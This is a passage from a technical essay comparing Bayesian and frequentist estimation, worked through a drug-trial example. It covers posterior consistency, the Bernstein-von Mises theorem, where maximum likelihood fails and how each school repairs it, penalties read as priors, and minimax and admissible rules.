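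The weakness is that the set only needs to have prior probability 1. A prior that puts all its probability on 40% satisfies the theorem with a set containing only 40%, yet its posterior stays at 40% whatever the trial finds. Miller replies that a sensible prior does much better, because if its density is positive everywhere, the exceptional values have a total length of zero. But he concedes that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a particular value is an exception.

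For a response rate, a stronger result removes the doubt. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) states that the posterior concentrates around θ₀ exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every interval around θ₀. A Beta(8,12) prior meets this condition for every rate. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) extends the guarantee to every sequence of throws of a die with any fixed number of sides, provided the prior gives enough probability to all reasonable regions. For more general models, Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior is consistent at θ₀ if the prior gives positive probability to distributions close to the true one and if tests can distinguish the true distribution from distant ones. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes that Schwartz's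 result, unlike Doob's, applies individually to each θ₀ that meets her conditions.

Diaconis and Freedman argue that consistency should matter even to someone who regards probability as pure belief, with no true θ behind the data. Their reason is that, under mild conditions, a person's prior is consistent if and only if anyone with any other prior is sure that the two of them will come to make the same predictions about future observations.

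### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Doob's theorem says where the posterior ends up. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes its shape on the way there. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, and its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, whatever the prior. In symbols,

max over sets A of | P(θ ∈ A | data) − N(θ̂, 1/I(θ₀))(A) | → 0,

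where N(θ̂, 1/I(θ₀))(A) is the probability that this normal distribution gives to the set A. The left-hand side, called the total variation distance, is the largest disagreement between the two distributions about any set. (Strictly it is a supremum, and it converges in probability when the data come from θ₀.)

With 300 responders among 1,200 patients, a Beta(8,12) prior gives a central 95% posterior range of about 22.8% to 27.7%. The frequentist range, 1.96 standard errors either side of 25%, is 22.6% to 27.4%. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that in large samples a Bayesian's 95% range contains the true value in about 95% of repeated trials, so Bayesians and frequentists can use each other's ranges.

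With enough data, the log-likelihood is almost a downward parabola near its peak, so the likelihood is almost a normal curve. The prior is almost constant over the narrow range where the likelihood is appreciable, so it nearly cancels out of the posterior, as a flat prior does exactly. Treating the prior as constant can require a lot of data to be accurate. With 1,200 patients, the range that matters is 22.5% to 27.5%, and the density of Beta(8,12) still almost doubles across it. With 120,000 patients, the range is a tenth as wide and the density rises by only 7%.

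Frequentists did much of the work on this theorem. According to *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Fischer, 2025), Laplace derived the normal approximation for a success rate in 1774, but only with a flat prior. Sergei Bernstein proved it for a general prior in lecture notes that his students at Kharkov published in 1917. Richard von Mises, who became the leading advocate of the frequency view, published a proof in 1919 that covered events with several outcomes. Neyman, who had attended Bernstein's lectures, proved von Mises's result again, announced it as new in 1928, and apologised in print in 1930. Le Cam, whose doctoral thesis Neyman supervised, gave a general version in 1953 and apparently coined the theorem's name.

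### Where the conditions fail

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions. Most resemble Cramér's conditions for maximum likelihood, including a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters and a true value inside its permitted range. The theorem also requires the prior density to be positive and continuous at the true value, and the posterior to be consistent.

Suppose a doctor is certain that the response rate lies between 30% and 60% and uses a flat prior over that range, but the true rate is 25%. After 300 of 1,200 patients respond, the posterior is concentrated just above 30%. Its mean is about 30.3% and its standard deviation is only about 0.3 points, a quarter of the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate. More patients would concentrate the posterior even more tightly near 30%, because the prior rules out the true rate.

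The prior can also keep mattering, less obviously, when the true value is at the edge of its range. Suppose a side effect's true rate is 0%. After 1,200 patients without it, the posterior mean is 0.08% under the flat prior and 0.66% under Beta(8,12). Both means approach zero as the number of patients grows, but the second stays about eight times as large as the first. Here the posterior's width shrinks like 1/n, as fast as the prior's effect, so that effect never becomes negligible relative to the width.

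The data may also be unable to identify the parameter. Suppose some patients never take their pills, nobody records which, and only those who take them can respond. The trial can then estimate only the product of two unknowns, the share who take the drug and the response rate among those who do. If the product is 25%, the response rate among takers could be anything from 25% to 100%. With independent flat priors on the two unknowns, the posterior mean of that response rate tends to 54% as the trial grows. If the doctors instead expect about 90% of patients to take the drug, and use a Beta(9,1) prior for that share, the mean tends to 29%. The gap between the two estimates remains however large the trial is. Doob's theorem does not cover this case, because different parameter values give the same distribution for the data.

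If the model is wrong, the Bayesian and frequentist results can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the 1,200 patients are 600 pairs of identical twins who always respond alike, but the model treats all 1,200 as independent. The estimate of 25% is still reasonable. The posterior standard deviation and the usual standard error are both about 1.25 points, but the estimate really varies by 1.77 points from trial to trial, so 95% intervals from either method contain the true rate only about 83% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved the general result, which *Variational bagging* (2025) summarises. Under a wrong model, the posterior usually still becomes normal, but its variance generally differs from the real variance of the estimate. A frequentist can estimate the real variance from the differences between pairs, while a Bayesian needs to change the model or adjust the posterior.

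### Priors on whole distributions

The remaining condition, a fixed number of parameters, has caused the most trouble. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman considered an unknown distribution on the positive integers, which has infinitely many parameters. He built a prior that gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, but whose posterior converged to a different distribution. Bayesians tended to answer that nobody would use such a prior. In 1986 Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed the same kind of failure with a type of prior that a practising Bayesian had recommended.

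Diaconis and Freedman estimate the centre θ of a series of measurements, each equal to θ plus an error from an unknown distribution that is symmetric about zero. They give θ a standard normal prior and the error distribution a symmetrised Dirichlet prior, a standard way to spread probability over whole distributions. The base of the Dirichlet prior, roughly the prior guess at the shape, is the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The true error distribution they choose is smooth and bounded, with its highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side. As the number of measurements grows, the Bayes estimate ends up close to θ + γ with probability about one half and close to θ − γ otherwise, where γ is a fixed distance. The average and the median of the measurements both converge to θ.

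This happens because, for such errors, the Bayes estimate behaves almost as if their distribution were known to be Cauchy. It then weights each candidate centre t by the product of 1/[1 + (X − t)²] over the measurements X. In an extreme case, θ = 0 and the errors are +2 and −2 in equal numbers. Each measurement then contributes an average factor of 1/5 at t = 0 but 1/4 at t = ±1.73. After 100 measurements, the two wrong centres each have about 5 billion times the weight of the right one. Chance decides which of the two has more weight, since even a 52 to 48 split between the errors favours one by a factor of more than 30,000. Smoothing the two error values into a curve with three peaks preserves the effect.

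The estimate in the counterexample would be consistent if the true error density had a single peak, and a different base can also fix the problem. Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone with a sharply defined prior should use it and need not worry about exceptions that have zero prior probability. They criticize the more common practice of choosing the details of a prior for mathematical convenience. They warn that when there are many parameters, "the prior can swamp the data", however much data there is.

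A flat prior does not guarantee consistent estimates. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied a prior for an unknown function of many yes-or-no variables. The prior is a mixture whose components each let the function depend only on the first few variables. With normal components the estimates are consistent for every function, but with flat ones "inconsistency is the rule".

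### Infinitely many means

An estimate can also be consistent while its stated uncertainty is wrong. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, considers an infinite list of unknown means β₁, β₂, …, each observed with an error variance of 1/n, as if from n measurements. In the main case, the prior for βᵢ is normal with mean zero and variance 1/i². The Bayes estimate multiplies the i-th observation by n/(n + i²). With n = 10,000, it keeps almost all of the first observation, half of the hundredth and about 1% of the thousandth.

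For every list with a finite sum of squares, the Bayes estimates converge to the truth. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem also holds for any fixed number of the means. But Freedman found that for the total squared error over the whole list, the posterior distribution does not merge with the distribution over repeated samples for a fixed list. The variance over repeated samples is seven-eighths of the posterior variance, because part of what the Bayesian treats as randomness in the means is a fixed bias for the frequentist. This bias varies with n, so the frequentist distribution lies far to the right of the Bayesian one at some sample sizes and far to the left at others. Measured in standard deviations, the gap has no upper limit. This happens for almost every list drawn from the prior, so a badly chosen prior is not the cause.

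Whether the two distributions of the total squared error merge depends on how fast the prior variances fall with i, and few analysts could justify a particular rate. The distributions merge if the variances fall exponentially but not if they fall like 1/i².

### How many parameters are too many

Freedman remarks that most of these problems already appear with about √n means, not just infinitely many, and later work has found the same threshold in other models. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proves that the normal approximation holds for a broad class of regression models with d parameters when n is much larger than d², up to a factor that depends on the model. Earlier proofs needed n to be much larger than d³. With 100 parameters, and ignoring the model-dependent factor, n now has to be much larger than 10,000 rather than a million.

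The requirement that n be much larger than d² cannot be weakened in general. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) cites a lower bound on the error proportional to d/√n, but notes that the critical number of parameters depends on the model. In linear regression with normal errors, for example, the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, and with a suitable prior n need only be much larger than d. *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (2025) discusses error bounds that replace d with an "effective dimension", which is sometimes much smaller.

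When the number of observations n is between d and d², where d is the number of parameters, the posterior can concentrate near its peak without being normal. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) derives explicit approximations for this range, with error at most of order d^(L+1)/n^L, where the analyst chooses L. With 100 parameters and 10,000 observations, d/√n is 1, which is too large to guarantee that the normal approximation is accurate, while the bound for L = 2 is 0.01 before constants. When n is only a fixed multiple of d, the posterior generally doesn't even concentrate. Bayesian and frequentist estimates can then keep differing as n and d grow together, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes how researchers calculate the performance of each separately. For linear regression with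 weak effects, *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) calculates how often Bayesian intervals contain the true value when the analyst's prior differs from the distribution that produced the effects.

Assuming that most predictors have no effect can restore the agreement. Li and Lu (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models*, make this assumption and use a prior that gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero. If the real effects are strong enough, the posterior concentrates on the relevant predictors and approaches the normal distribution that an analyst would have obtained by knowing them in advance. In logistic regression with d predictors and n observations, it is enough for the square of the smallest real effect to exceed a multiple of log(d)/n. The prior's other details then stop mattering, but only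 because its assumption that few predictors have an effect is correct.

### Checking a particular case

These theorems describe what happens as the sample size grows without bound, but an analyst has one finite sample. With a single parameter, the simplest check is to compare the prior weight with the sample size, calculate how far the prior shifts the estimate, and compare that shift with the standard error. If the analyst judges a tenth of a standard error small enough to ignore, the trial needs about 4,800 patients under the Beta(8,12) prior.

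Estimates can be close under different priors even when the prior still affects a decision, so it is better to compare the quantity the decision depends on. With 30 responders among 120 patients, the estimated response rate is 25.4% under a Beta(1,1) prior and 27.1% under a Beta(8,12) prior. But the probability that the response rate exceeds 30% is about 12% under the first prior and 22% under the second. A company that would continue development only if that probability were above 20% would stop under the first prior and continue under the second.

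Models with many parameters rarely have a single prior weight, so the analyst can instead refit the model under a second plausible prior. For the patients who may not take their pills, refitting would reveal the problem by giving 29% instead of 54%. The second prior has to differ where the first might be wrong, since two priors that both exclude rates below 30% would give nearly the same wrong answer. Changing the prior would also not reveal that the patients were twins.

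Diaconis and Freedman also recommend a check they call the "what if" method. The analyst invents data, calculates the posterior and asks whether it is a sensible response to those data. With measurements simulated from their three-peaked distribution, the Bayesian estimate would settle on one side of the centre or the other, while the median would stay close to the centre.

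## Where maximum likelihood fails and how each school repairs it

For the side effect that none of the 12 patients had, the likelihood of the rate θ is (1 − θ)¹². It is highest at θ = 0, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is exactly 0%. The usual standard error, √[θ(1 − θ)/12], is also zero at this estimate, which wrongly implies certainty that the side effect never happens. A side effect with a rate of 5% would be absent from 54% of such trials, and one with a rate of 22% would be absent from 5% of them. The standard error formula fails here because it assumes that the likelihood curve is level at its peak, but this curve is still sloping at θ = 0, the edge of the range.

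### Coefficients that run to infinity

Logistic regression, the standard model for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several predictors, sets the log odds of the outcome equal to a constant plus each predictor times its own coefficient. Suppose the three responders in the drug trial all carried a certain gene variant and none of the other nine patients did. Raising the variant's coefficient while lowering the constant makes all 12 outcomes more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 without reaching a maximum, and the estimated coefficient is infinite.

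Statisticians call such data separated. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) cites Albert and Anderson's theorem that a finite estimate exists only if the outcomes overlap. Outcomes overlap when no weighted sum of the predictors has a cutoff with all the responders on one side and all the non-responders on the other, even if ties at the cutoff are allowed.

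Software often returns a finite number anyway, because it stops when the likelihood has almost stopped rising. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, rated basketball teams from 262 NBA games, using a model in which the log odds that one team beats another equal the difference between their abilities. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The software gave no warning and put their ability 19.24 below that of the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, though both numbers should be infinite. The gap is only 0.02 standard errors, so a test using these numbers would find no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 games.

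### Two readings per patient

More data would fix both of these problems, but not the one Neyman and Scott (1948) described in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. Suppose a nurse takes two blood pressure readings from each of n patients with the same monitor. Patient i has their own true mean μᵢ, and the monitor's error variance σ² is the same for everyone. The nurse wants to estimate σ².

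For each patient, the likelihood is highest when μᵢ is the midpoint of the two readings. If the readings differ by dᵢ, each lies dᵢ/2 from the midpoint, and their squared deviations add up to dᵢ²/2. The log-likelihood is then a constant plus

−n log σ² − (d₁² + … + dₙ²)/(4σ²),

which peaks at σ² = (d₁² + … + dₙ²)/(4n). The difference between two independent readings has variance 2σ², so dᵢ² averages 2σ² and the estimate converges to σ²/2. With k readings per patient, it converges to (1 − 1/k)σ².

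Two readings are always at least as close to their midpoint as to the true mean, in total squared distance, so measuring spread from the midpoint tends to underestimate σ². Each new patient brings another unknown mean and the same bias, so adding patients doesn't remove it. Neyman and Scott called the means "incidental" parameters, because each affects only a few observations, and σ² a "structural" one. They granted that doubling the estimate fixes this example, but pointed out that the result is no longer the maximum-likelihood estimate. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) adds that finding the right correction is generally hard.

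*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (Spanos, 2013) attributes the failure to the model. Spanos argues that maximum likelihood was never meant for models in which the number of parameters grows with the sample, and that its inconsistency here should count in its favour, as a warning that the data hold too little information about each parameter. The theorems do exclude this case, as Spanos says, but the model describes the nurse's readings accurately, and the readings are enough to estimate σ² consistently.

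The nurse would not notice the problem from the estimate alone, but *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) uses a check that would reveal it. The sum of squared deviations divided by the true σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. For 100 patients, its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is 14. If σ² is replaced by its maximum-likelihood estimate, the ratio is always exactly 200.

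### A likelihood without a ceiling

A doctor might model blood pressure readings as a mixture of two normal distributions, where each reading is equally likely to come from either group and each group has its own mean and standard deviation. Suppose the readings are 118, 121 and 127, the first group's mean is exactly 118, and the second group has mean 122 and variance 14, the values that best fit all three readings. If the first group's standard deviation is 0.1, the likelihood is 8 times that of the best single normal distribution. At 0.001, it is over 800 times as high. As this standard deviation shrinks to zero, the density at 118 grows without limit, while the second group keeps the density at the other two readings above zero. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and it is highest for models in which the first group has implausibly little spread.

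The likelihood becomes infinite because the model treats each reading as an exact point. Monitors round to whole numbers, and the probability of a rounded reading can't exceed 1. Accounting for this rounding removes the infinity but not the underlying problem, since a fit whose first group produces only readings of 118 still has about twice the likelihood of the single normal distribution.

### Hundreds of predictors

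Textbooks often treat maximum likelihood as safe with five or ten observations per parameter. Sur and Candès (2018) tested this in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* by simulating 4,000 observations with 800 independent, normally distributed predictors. The estimates clustered around 1.499 times the true coefficients. Multiplying the log odds by 1.499 turns a patient's true outcome probability of 80% into an estimate of 89%, before adding random error.

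The estimates also varied more than they should. For predictors with no effect, their standard deviation was about 4.75, compared with the 2.66 calculated from the Fisher information. A likelihood-ratio test of a coefficient that was zero gave a p-value below 5% in 10.8% of runs, and one below 0.01% in 0.136% of runs, almost 14 times the correct rate. With ten observations per predictor, the estimates were still about 17% too large.

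With many predictors, some weighted sum of them will sort the outcomes fairly well by chance, and maximum likelihood fits that chance pattern with large coefficients. With enough predictors, the sorting is perfect and the estimate doesn't exist. Candès and Sur calculated the threshold for normally distributed predictors in large samples. If the predictors have no effect, the threshold is 0.5 predictors per observation when the outcomes are evenly split and 0.255 when 90% of them are the same. In the second case, about 1,020 irrelevant predictors are enough to sort 4,000 observations perfectly. Real effects lower the threshold further.

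This bias comes from maximum likelihood itself, not from the data. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, study the overall size R of the coefficients, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Their analysis suggests that with d predictors, maximum likelihood overestimates R by an amount of order R²d/n. They prove this for a limit in which d and n grow together, and conjecture that it holds in finite samples. They also construct an estimator that uses no prior, avoids this bias, and has the smallest possible worst-case error up to a constant factor.

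### The repairs side by side

| Data | Maximum likelihood | Frequentist repair | Bayesian repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects in 12 patients | 0% | Firth's penalty gives 3.8% | Jeffreys's prior gives a posterior mean of 3.8% |
| Separated outcomes | Infinite coefficient | Firth's penalty or a ridge penalty | Proper prior for the coefficient |
| Two readings per patient | Half the true variance | Likelihood of the differences | Integrate over the patients' means |
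| Mixture of normals | No maximum | Local peak, or a lower limit on the spreads | Prior with little weight on tiny spreads |
| 800 predictors, 4,000 observations | Coefficients 50% too large | Rescaling or a penalty | Prior centred on zero |

In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed maximising the log-likelihood plus half the logarithm of the Fisher information. With several coefficients, the determinant of the information matrix takes the place of the information. Firth's aim was the frequentist one of reducing bias. His penalty removes the largest part of it, so that in logistic regression with a fixed number of predictors the remaining bias shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n as the sample size n grows. Adding the penalty is the same as multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the information, which is Jeffreys's prior. Firth's estimate is therefore the posterior mode under that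 prior, on the log-odds scale.

For the side effect, the information on the log-odds scale is 12θ(1 − θ). Multiplying the likelihood, (1 − θ)¹², by the square root of this information gives a curve proportional to θ^½(1 − θ)^12½, which peaks at 0.5/13, or 3.8%. For the gene variant, the penalty adds half a responder and half a non-responder to each group. The estimated response rates become 3.5/4, or 87.5%, for carriers and 0.5/10, or 5%, for the others, so the estimated coefficient is 4.9 instead of infinite. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimates are always finite as long as no predictor is an exact combination of the others. A flat prior on the coefficient would not help, because the likelihood of separated data stays close to 1 for all large coefficients, which makes the area under the posterior infinite.

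The two schools' repairs also coincide for the blood pressure readings. Spanos discards the midpoints and applies maximum likelihood to the differences alone, which have mean zero and variance 2σ². The resulting estimate, (d₁² + … + dₙ²)/(2n), converges to σ². A Bayesian can instead keep all the data, give each μᵢ a flat prior and integrate over it. Each integral contributes a factor of σ, and what remains is the likelihood of the differences. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) explains that maximising over an unwanted parameter and integrating over it agree if the likelihood is normal in all the parameters jointly, because the factor is then constant. They disagree in this model because the n integrals contribute a factor of σⁿ, which varies with the parameter being estimated.

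So the repair comes more from the integration than from the prior. *RKL* (2017) notes that the joint posterior mode, which uses a prior but no integration, is inconsistent here, as maximum likelihood is. Integration can also fail if the prior is wrong. The information about each patient's mean is 2/σ², so Jeffreys's prior contains a factor of 1/σ per patient, which cancels the factor from the integral. *Objective Priors* (2011) reports that the resulting estimate is inconsistent, whereas the reference prior, proportional to 1/σ², gives a consistent one.

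An informative prior can fail in a different way, by understating how much patients' means vary. Suppose a doctor gives every patient's mean a normal prior centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5, when the means really vary with a standard deviation of 20. Much of the variation between patients is then counted as monitor error. If the true σ² is 36, the posterior settles near 363, and measuring more patients does not correct it. *Bayesian variance estimation in the Gaussian sequence model with partial information* (2019) shows for an equivalent problem that the posterior can be inconsistent under all "natural" priors, and constructs a mixture prior that links the means and restores consistency.

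Taking differences works only for some models. Suppose that doctors treat one patient in each of many matched pairs, that every pair has its own baseline log odds of recovery, and that treatment adds β to the log odds. Suppose also that exactly one patient recovers in 100 of the pairs, and that the treated patient recovers in 75 of those. The best-fitting baseline for each of these 100 pairs is −β/2, so the likelihood peaks at an odds ratio of 9. Maximum likelihood again fails, since the correct answer is 75/25, or 3.

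Chamberlain's *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* repairs this with conditional likelihood. Given that exactly one patient in a pair recovered, the probability that it was the treated one is e^β/(1 + e^β), which doesn't depend on the baseline. Chamberlain also proposes giving the baselines a distribution, an approach known as random effects. According to *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2004), the usual version requires the "unpalatable" assumption that these effects are uncorrelated with the predictors. Chamberlain instead lets their distribution depend on the predictors. A Bayesian who puts a prior on the baselines must also choose whether to let it depend on the predictors.

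For the mixture, a frequentist can settle for a local peak, since the consistency theorems don't guarantee that the highest peak is the consistent one, or can set a lower limit on each group's standard deviation. A Bayesian can use a prior whose density falls to zero quickly enough as the standard deviation does. Integrating over the parameters also helps, because the spike in the likelihood narrows about as fast as it grows taller. Yuan proposes combining Bayesian estimation and maximum likelihood in one model. In a genetic study, earlier research may already have established the average trait value for each genotype, so Yuan puts a prior on the averages and estimates the mixing proportions and variances by maximum likelihood.

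When there are many predictors, Sur and Candès divide the maximum likelihood estimates by the factor they calculated, which depends only on the ratio of predictors to observations and the overall strength of the effects. They estimate that strength by fitting the model to smaller and smaller subsamples until the maximum likelihood estimate no longer exists. Their correction works only if the full data have a maximum likelihood estimate, but Firth's penalty gives estimates even when they do not. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, simulated 100 settings with 2,000 observations each. In the 22 settings where maximum likelihood should give an estimate, Firth's estimates averaged 1.02 times the true coefficients. In most of the others they were too small. A simple formula, conjectured from simulations, predicts by how much if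 the intercept is not too large.

### Is a penalty a prior under another name?

The commonest penalties are simpler than Firth's. In linear regression, ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose that the noise has variance σ² and that each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Minus the logarithm of the posterior is then a constant plus

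(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) + (sum of squared coefficients)/(2τ²).

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge criterion with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge estimate is therefore the posterior mode, which is also the posterior mean because the posterior is normal. The ratio σ²/τ² is the prior weight m, which was 1 in the blood pressure example. Adding the penalty (μ − 130)² to the sum of squares for those three readings therefore gives 124, the same estimate as the prior did.

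The lasso penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. By the same algebra, the lasso estimate is the posterior mode under a Laplace (double exponential) prior, with density proportional to exp(−|β|/b) and λ = 2σ²/b. But this posterior isn't normal, so its mean differs from its mode. The table shows the estimates of a single effect measured with variance 1, where both priors have mean zero and variance 2.

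| Estimate | Measured effect 0.8 | Measured effect 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.80 | 5.00 |
| Ridge (mode and mean, normal prior) | 0.53 | 3.33 |
| Lasso (mode, Laplace prior) | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Posterior mean, Laplace prior | 0.39 | 4.00 |

People use the lasso largely because it sets small effects to exactly zero, which drops those predictors from the model. A Bayesian with the Laplace prior and squared-error loss would never do this, because the estimate would be the posterior mean, which is 0.39 here. The posterior also gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero, so someone who believes that many effects are exactly zero needs a prior with positive probability at zero.

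In a blog post, *An economist wrote in, asking why it would make sense to fit*, Gelman argues that priors and regularisers (penalties) differ only in wording. He imagines a Bayesian's "evil twin", who copies everything the Bayesian does but talks about regularisers instead of priors. Gelman says the change doesn't really matter, except that the twin may find it harder to justify the choices without a model of how the parameters arose. A commenter replied that the copying goes both ways, since the Laplace prior seems to have become popular with some Bayesians only after the lasso.

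The claim holds for the formula at the peak, but the twins would choose the size of the penalty differently. A Bayesian sets τ from knowledge of similar effects or gives τ a prior of its own. A frequentist often chooses λ by cross-validation, leaving out part of the data, predicting it from the rest and keeping the λ that predicts best. A λ chosen from the present data does not correspond to a prior set without those data. Firth's multiplier of one half comes from the bias calculation, and Kosmidis and Firth note that analysts can tune it to improve predictions. Firth's penalty also depends on which patients are in the study, because the information does, whereas beliefs about a gene variant's effect would not change just because different patients enrolled.

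Bayesians and frequentists can also start from the same formula and reach different estimates. Sterzinger (2026), in *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, replaces each outcome with a weighted average of the outcome and a prediction made in advance, then applies ordinary maximum likelihood. In the drug trial, a weight of 37.5% on the outcomes and a prediction of 40% for every patient give 34.4%, the same estimate as the Beta(8,12) prior. But with many predictors, Sterzinger calculates where such estimates settle over repeated samples and corrects them for the distance from the truth. A Bayesian who believed the prior would have no reason to make that correction.

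## When a prior lowers the error of an estimate

Ridge regression and the Beta(8,12) prior both move an estimate away from the value that fits the data best. This adds bias and reduces variance, so it can make the error smaller or larger. For the drug trial, we can use algebra to find whether the error is smaller or larger at each possible response rate.

### Risk and the worst case

The risk of an estimation rule T is its average loss over repeated samples when the parameter has the value θ:

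R(T, θ) = E[L(T, θ)].

Under squared error loss, a rule's risk is its mean squared error, which equals its variance plus its squared bias. The mean covers every result the trial could produce, so the risk depends on θ but not on the observed data. Each rule therefore has a risk curve over θ.

Suppose a rule adds m imaginary patients, k of them responders, to the x responders among n real patients, and reports (x + k)/(n + m). Its bias is (k − mθ)/(n + m), and its risk is

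[nθ(1 − θ) + (k − mθ)²]/(n + m)².

When k and m are zero, this is the risk of maximum likelihood, θ(1 − θ)/12 for 12 patients. It is highest at a response rate of 50%, where it is 0.0208, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 percentage points.

A cautious statistician might look for the rule whose highest risk is as low as possible. Statisticians call such a rule minimax. To find it here, make half of the imaginary patients responders, so that k = m/2. The top line of the formula becomes (n − m²)θ(1 − θ) + m²/4, and if m = √n, the part that depends on θ disappears. The rule is then

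(x + √n/2)/(n + √n),

and its risk is n/[4(n + √n)²] at every θ. With 12 patients the risk is 0.0125, and after 3 responders the estimate is 30.6%.

This rule is the posterior mean under a Beta(1.73,1.73) prior, which proves that it is minimax. The posterior mean minimizes expected loss after each possible result, so it also minimizes risk averaged over its own prior. A rule whose risk stayed below 0.0125 at every θ would have a smaller average than this one, which is impossible. The lecture notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* call the relation between the Bayesian and minimax approaches a duality. The minimax statistician acts like a Bayesian whose prior makes the problem as hard as possible.

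Nobody would hold that prior as a belief about the drug, because its weight grows with the size of the trial, from 3.5 patients in a trial of 12 to 35 in a trial of 1,200. The minimax rule can also have a higher risk than maximum likelihood, about three times as high with 12 patients and a true rate of 5%. With 1,200 patients, it lowers the worst-case risk by only about 6%, and it does worse than maximum likelihood unless the true rate is between 38% and 62%.

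The result also depends on the loss function. Suppose the loss is the squared error divided by θ(1 − θ), so that the same error counts about five times as much at a true rate of 5% as at 50%. The proportion of responders then has a risk of 1/12 at every θ, and it is the Bayes estimate under a flat prior. By the same argument as before, maximum likelihood is minimax under this loss.

The table gives the risk under ordinary squared error for 12 patients.

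| True response rate | Maximum likelihood | Minimax rule | Beta(8,12) prior | Always 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0.0362 | 0.0900 |
| 25% | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 0.0110 | 0.0225 |
| 40% | 0.0200 | 0.0125 | 0.0028 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0208 | 0.0125 | 0.0068 | 0.0100 |
| 70% | 0.0175 | 0.0125 | 0.0376 | 0.0900 |

No rule has the lowest risk in every row. To rank the rules, a statistician has to reduce each rule's risk curve to a single number, either its maximum or a weighted average over the possible rates.

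### Admissible rules and Wald's theorem

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher for any θ and lower for at least one. A dominated rule can be discarded without weighting the values of θ. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

The proportion of responders among the first six of 12 patients is an inadmissible estimate of the response rate, because using all 12 halves the risk at every rate strictly between 0% and 100%. Less obviously, both of the usual estimates of a normal distribution's variance are inadmissible under squared error. The maximum likelihood estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the unbiased one. With 12 observations, dividing the sum of squared deviations by 13 instead of 12 lowers the error further, from 0.160σ⁴ to 0.154σ⁴, whatever the true variance.

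Knowing something about θ for certain can also make a rule inadmissible. If the doctors knew that no drug of this kind helps more than 60% of patients, they could report 60% whenever the observed proportion was higher. Each such change would bring the estimate closer to the truth, and the doctors would need to know only the limit, without a prior distribution over the values below it.

With no such limit, the proportion of responders is admissible. Dividing the loss by θ(1 − θ) multiplies every rule's risk at a given θ by the same factor, so it cannot change which rules dominate which. Under that loss, the proportion is the only rule that minimizes average risk for a flat prior. A rule that dominated it would have to match or beat that average, so no such rule exists. But Charles Stein proved that maximum likelihood is inadmissible when three or more normal means are estimated together. In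 a passage that *Decision Theory* reproduces, Christian Robert concludes that it is hopeless to look for a single best estimator unless statisticians restrict the estimators they consider or use prior information.

Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. The conditions hold, for example, if θ has only finitely many possible values.

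Suppose the response rate can only be 25% or 40%. Each rule then has two risks, one for each rate, which can serve as the coordinates of a point on a graph. Tossing a coin to choose between two rules gives a point on the straight line between theirs, so the attainable points form a region without dents. The admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge, where lowering one risk means raising the other. Through any point on that edge runs a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line determines a weight p, and the rule at the point of contact has the smallest possible value of

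p × (risk at 25%) + (1 − p) × (risk at 40%).

This sum is the average risk under a prior that gives the 25% rate probability p, so the rule is a Bayes rule for that prior.

Admissibility is a very weak recommendation for a rule, so it gives a frequentist little reason to become a Bayesian. The rule that always estimates 40% is admissible. Its risk is zero when the true rate is 40%, so a rule that dominated it would also need zero risk there. All 13 possible results can occur at that rate, so that rule would have to report 40% after every one of them, which would make it the same rule. Yet the risk of always estimating 40% is 0.36 if the drug helps everyone. A rule that discards one patient's result and reports the proportion among the other 11 is inadmissible, but its risk never exceeds 0.023.

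The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable prior exists, not that it describes what anyone knows about the drug. Maximum likelihood meets the theorem's condition too, because the proportion of responders is the limit of the posterior means under Beta(ε, ε) as ε shrinks to zero. Wald's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer 34% to 25%.

### Spanos's objection

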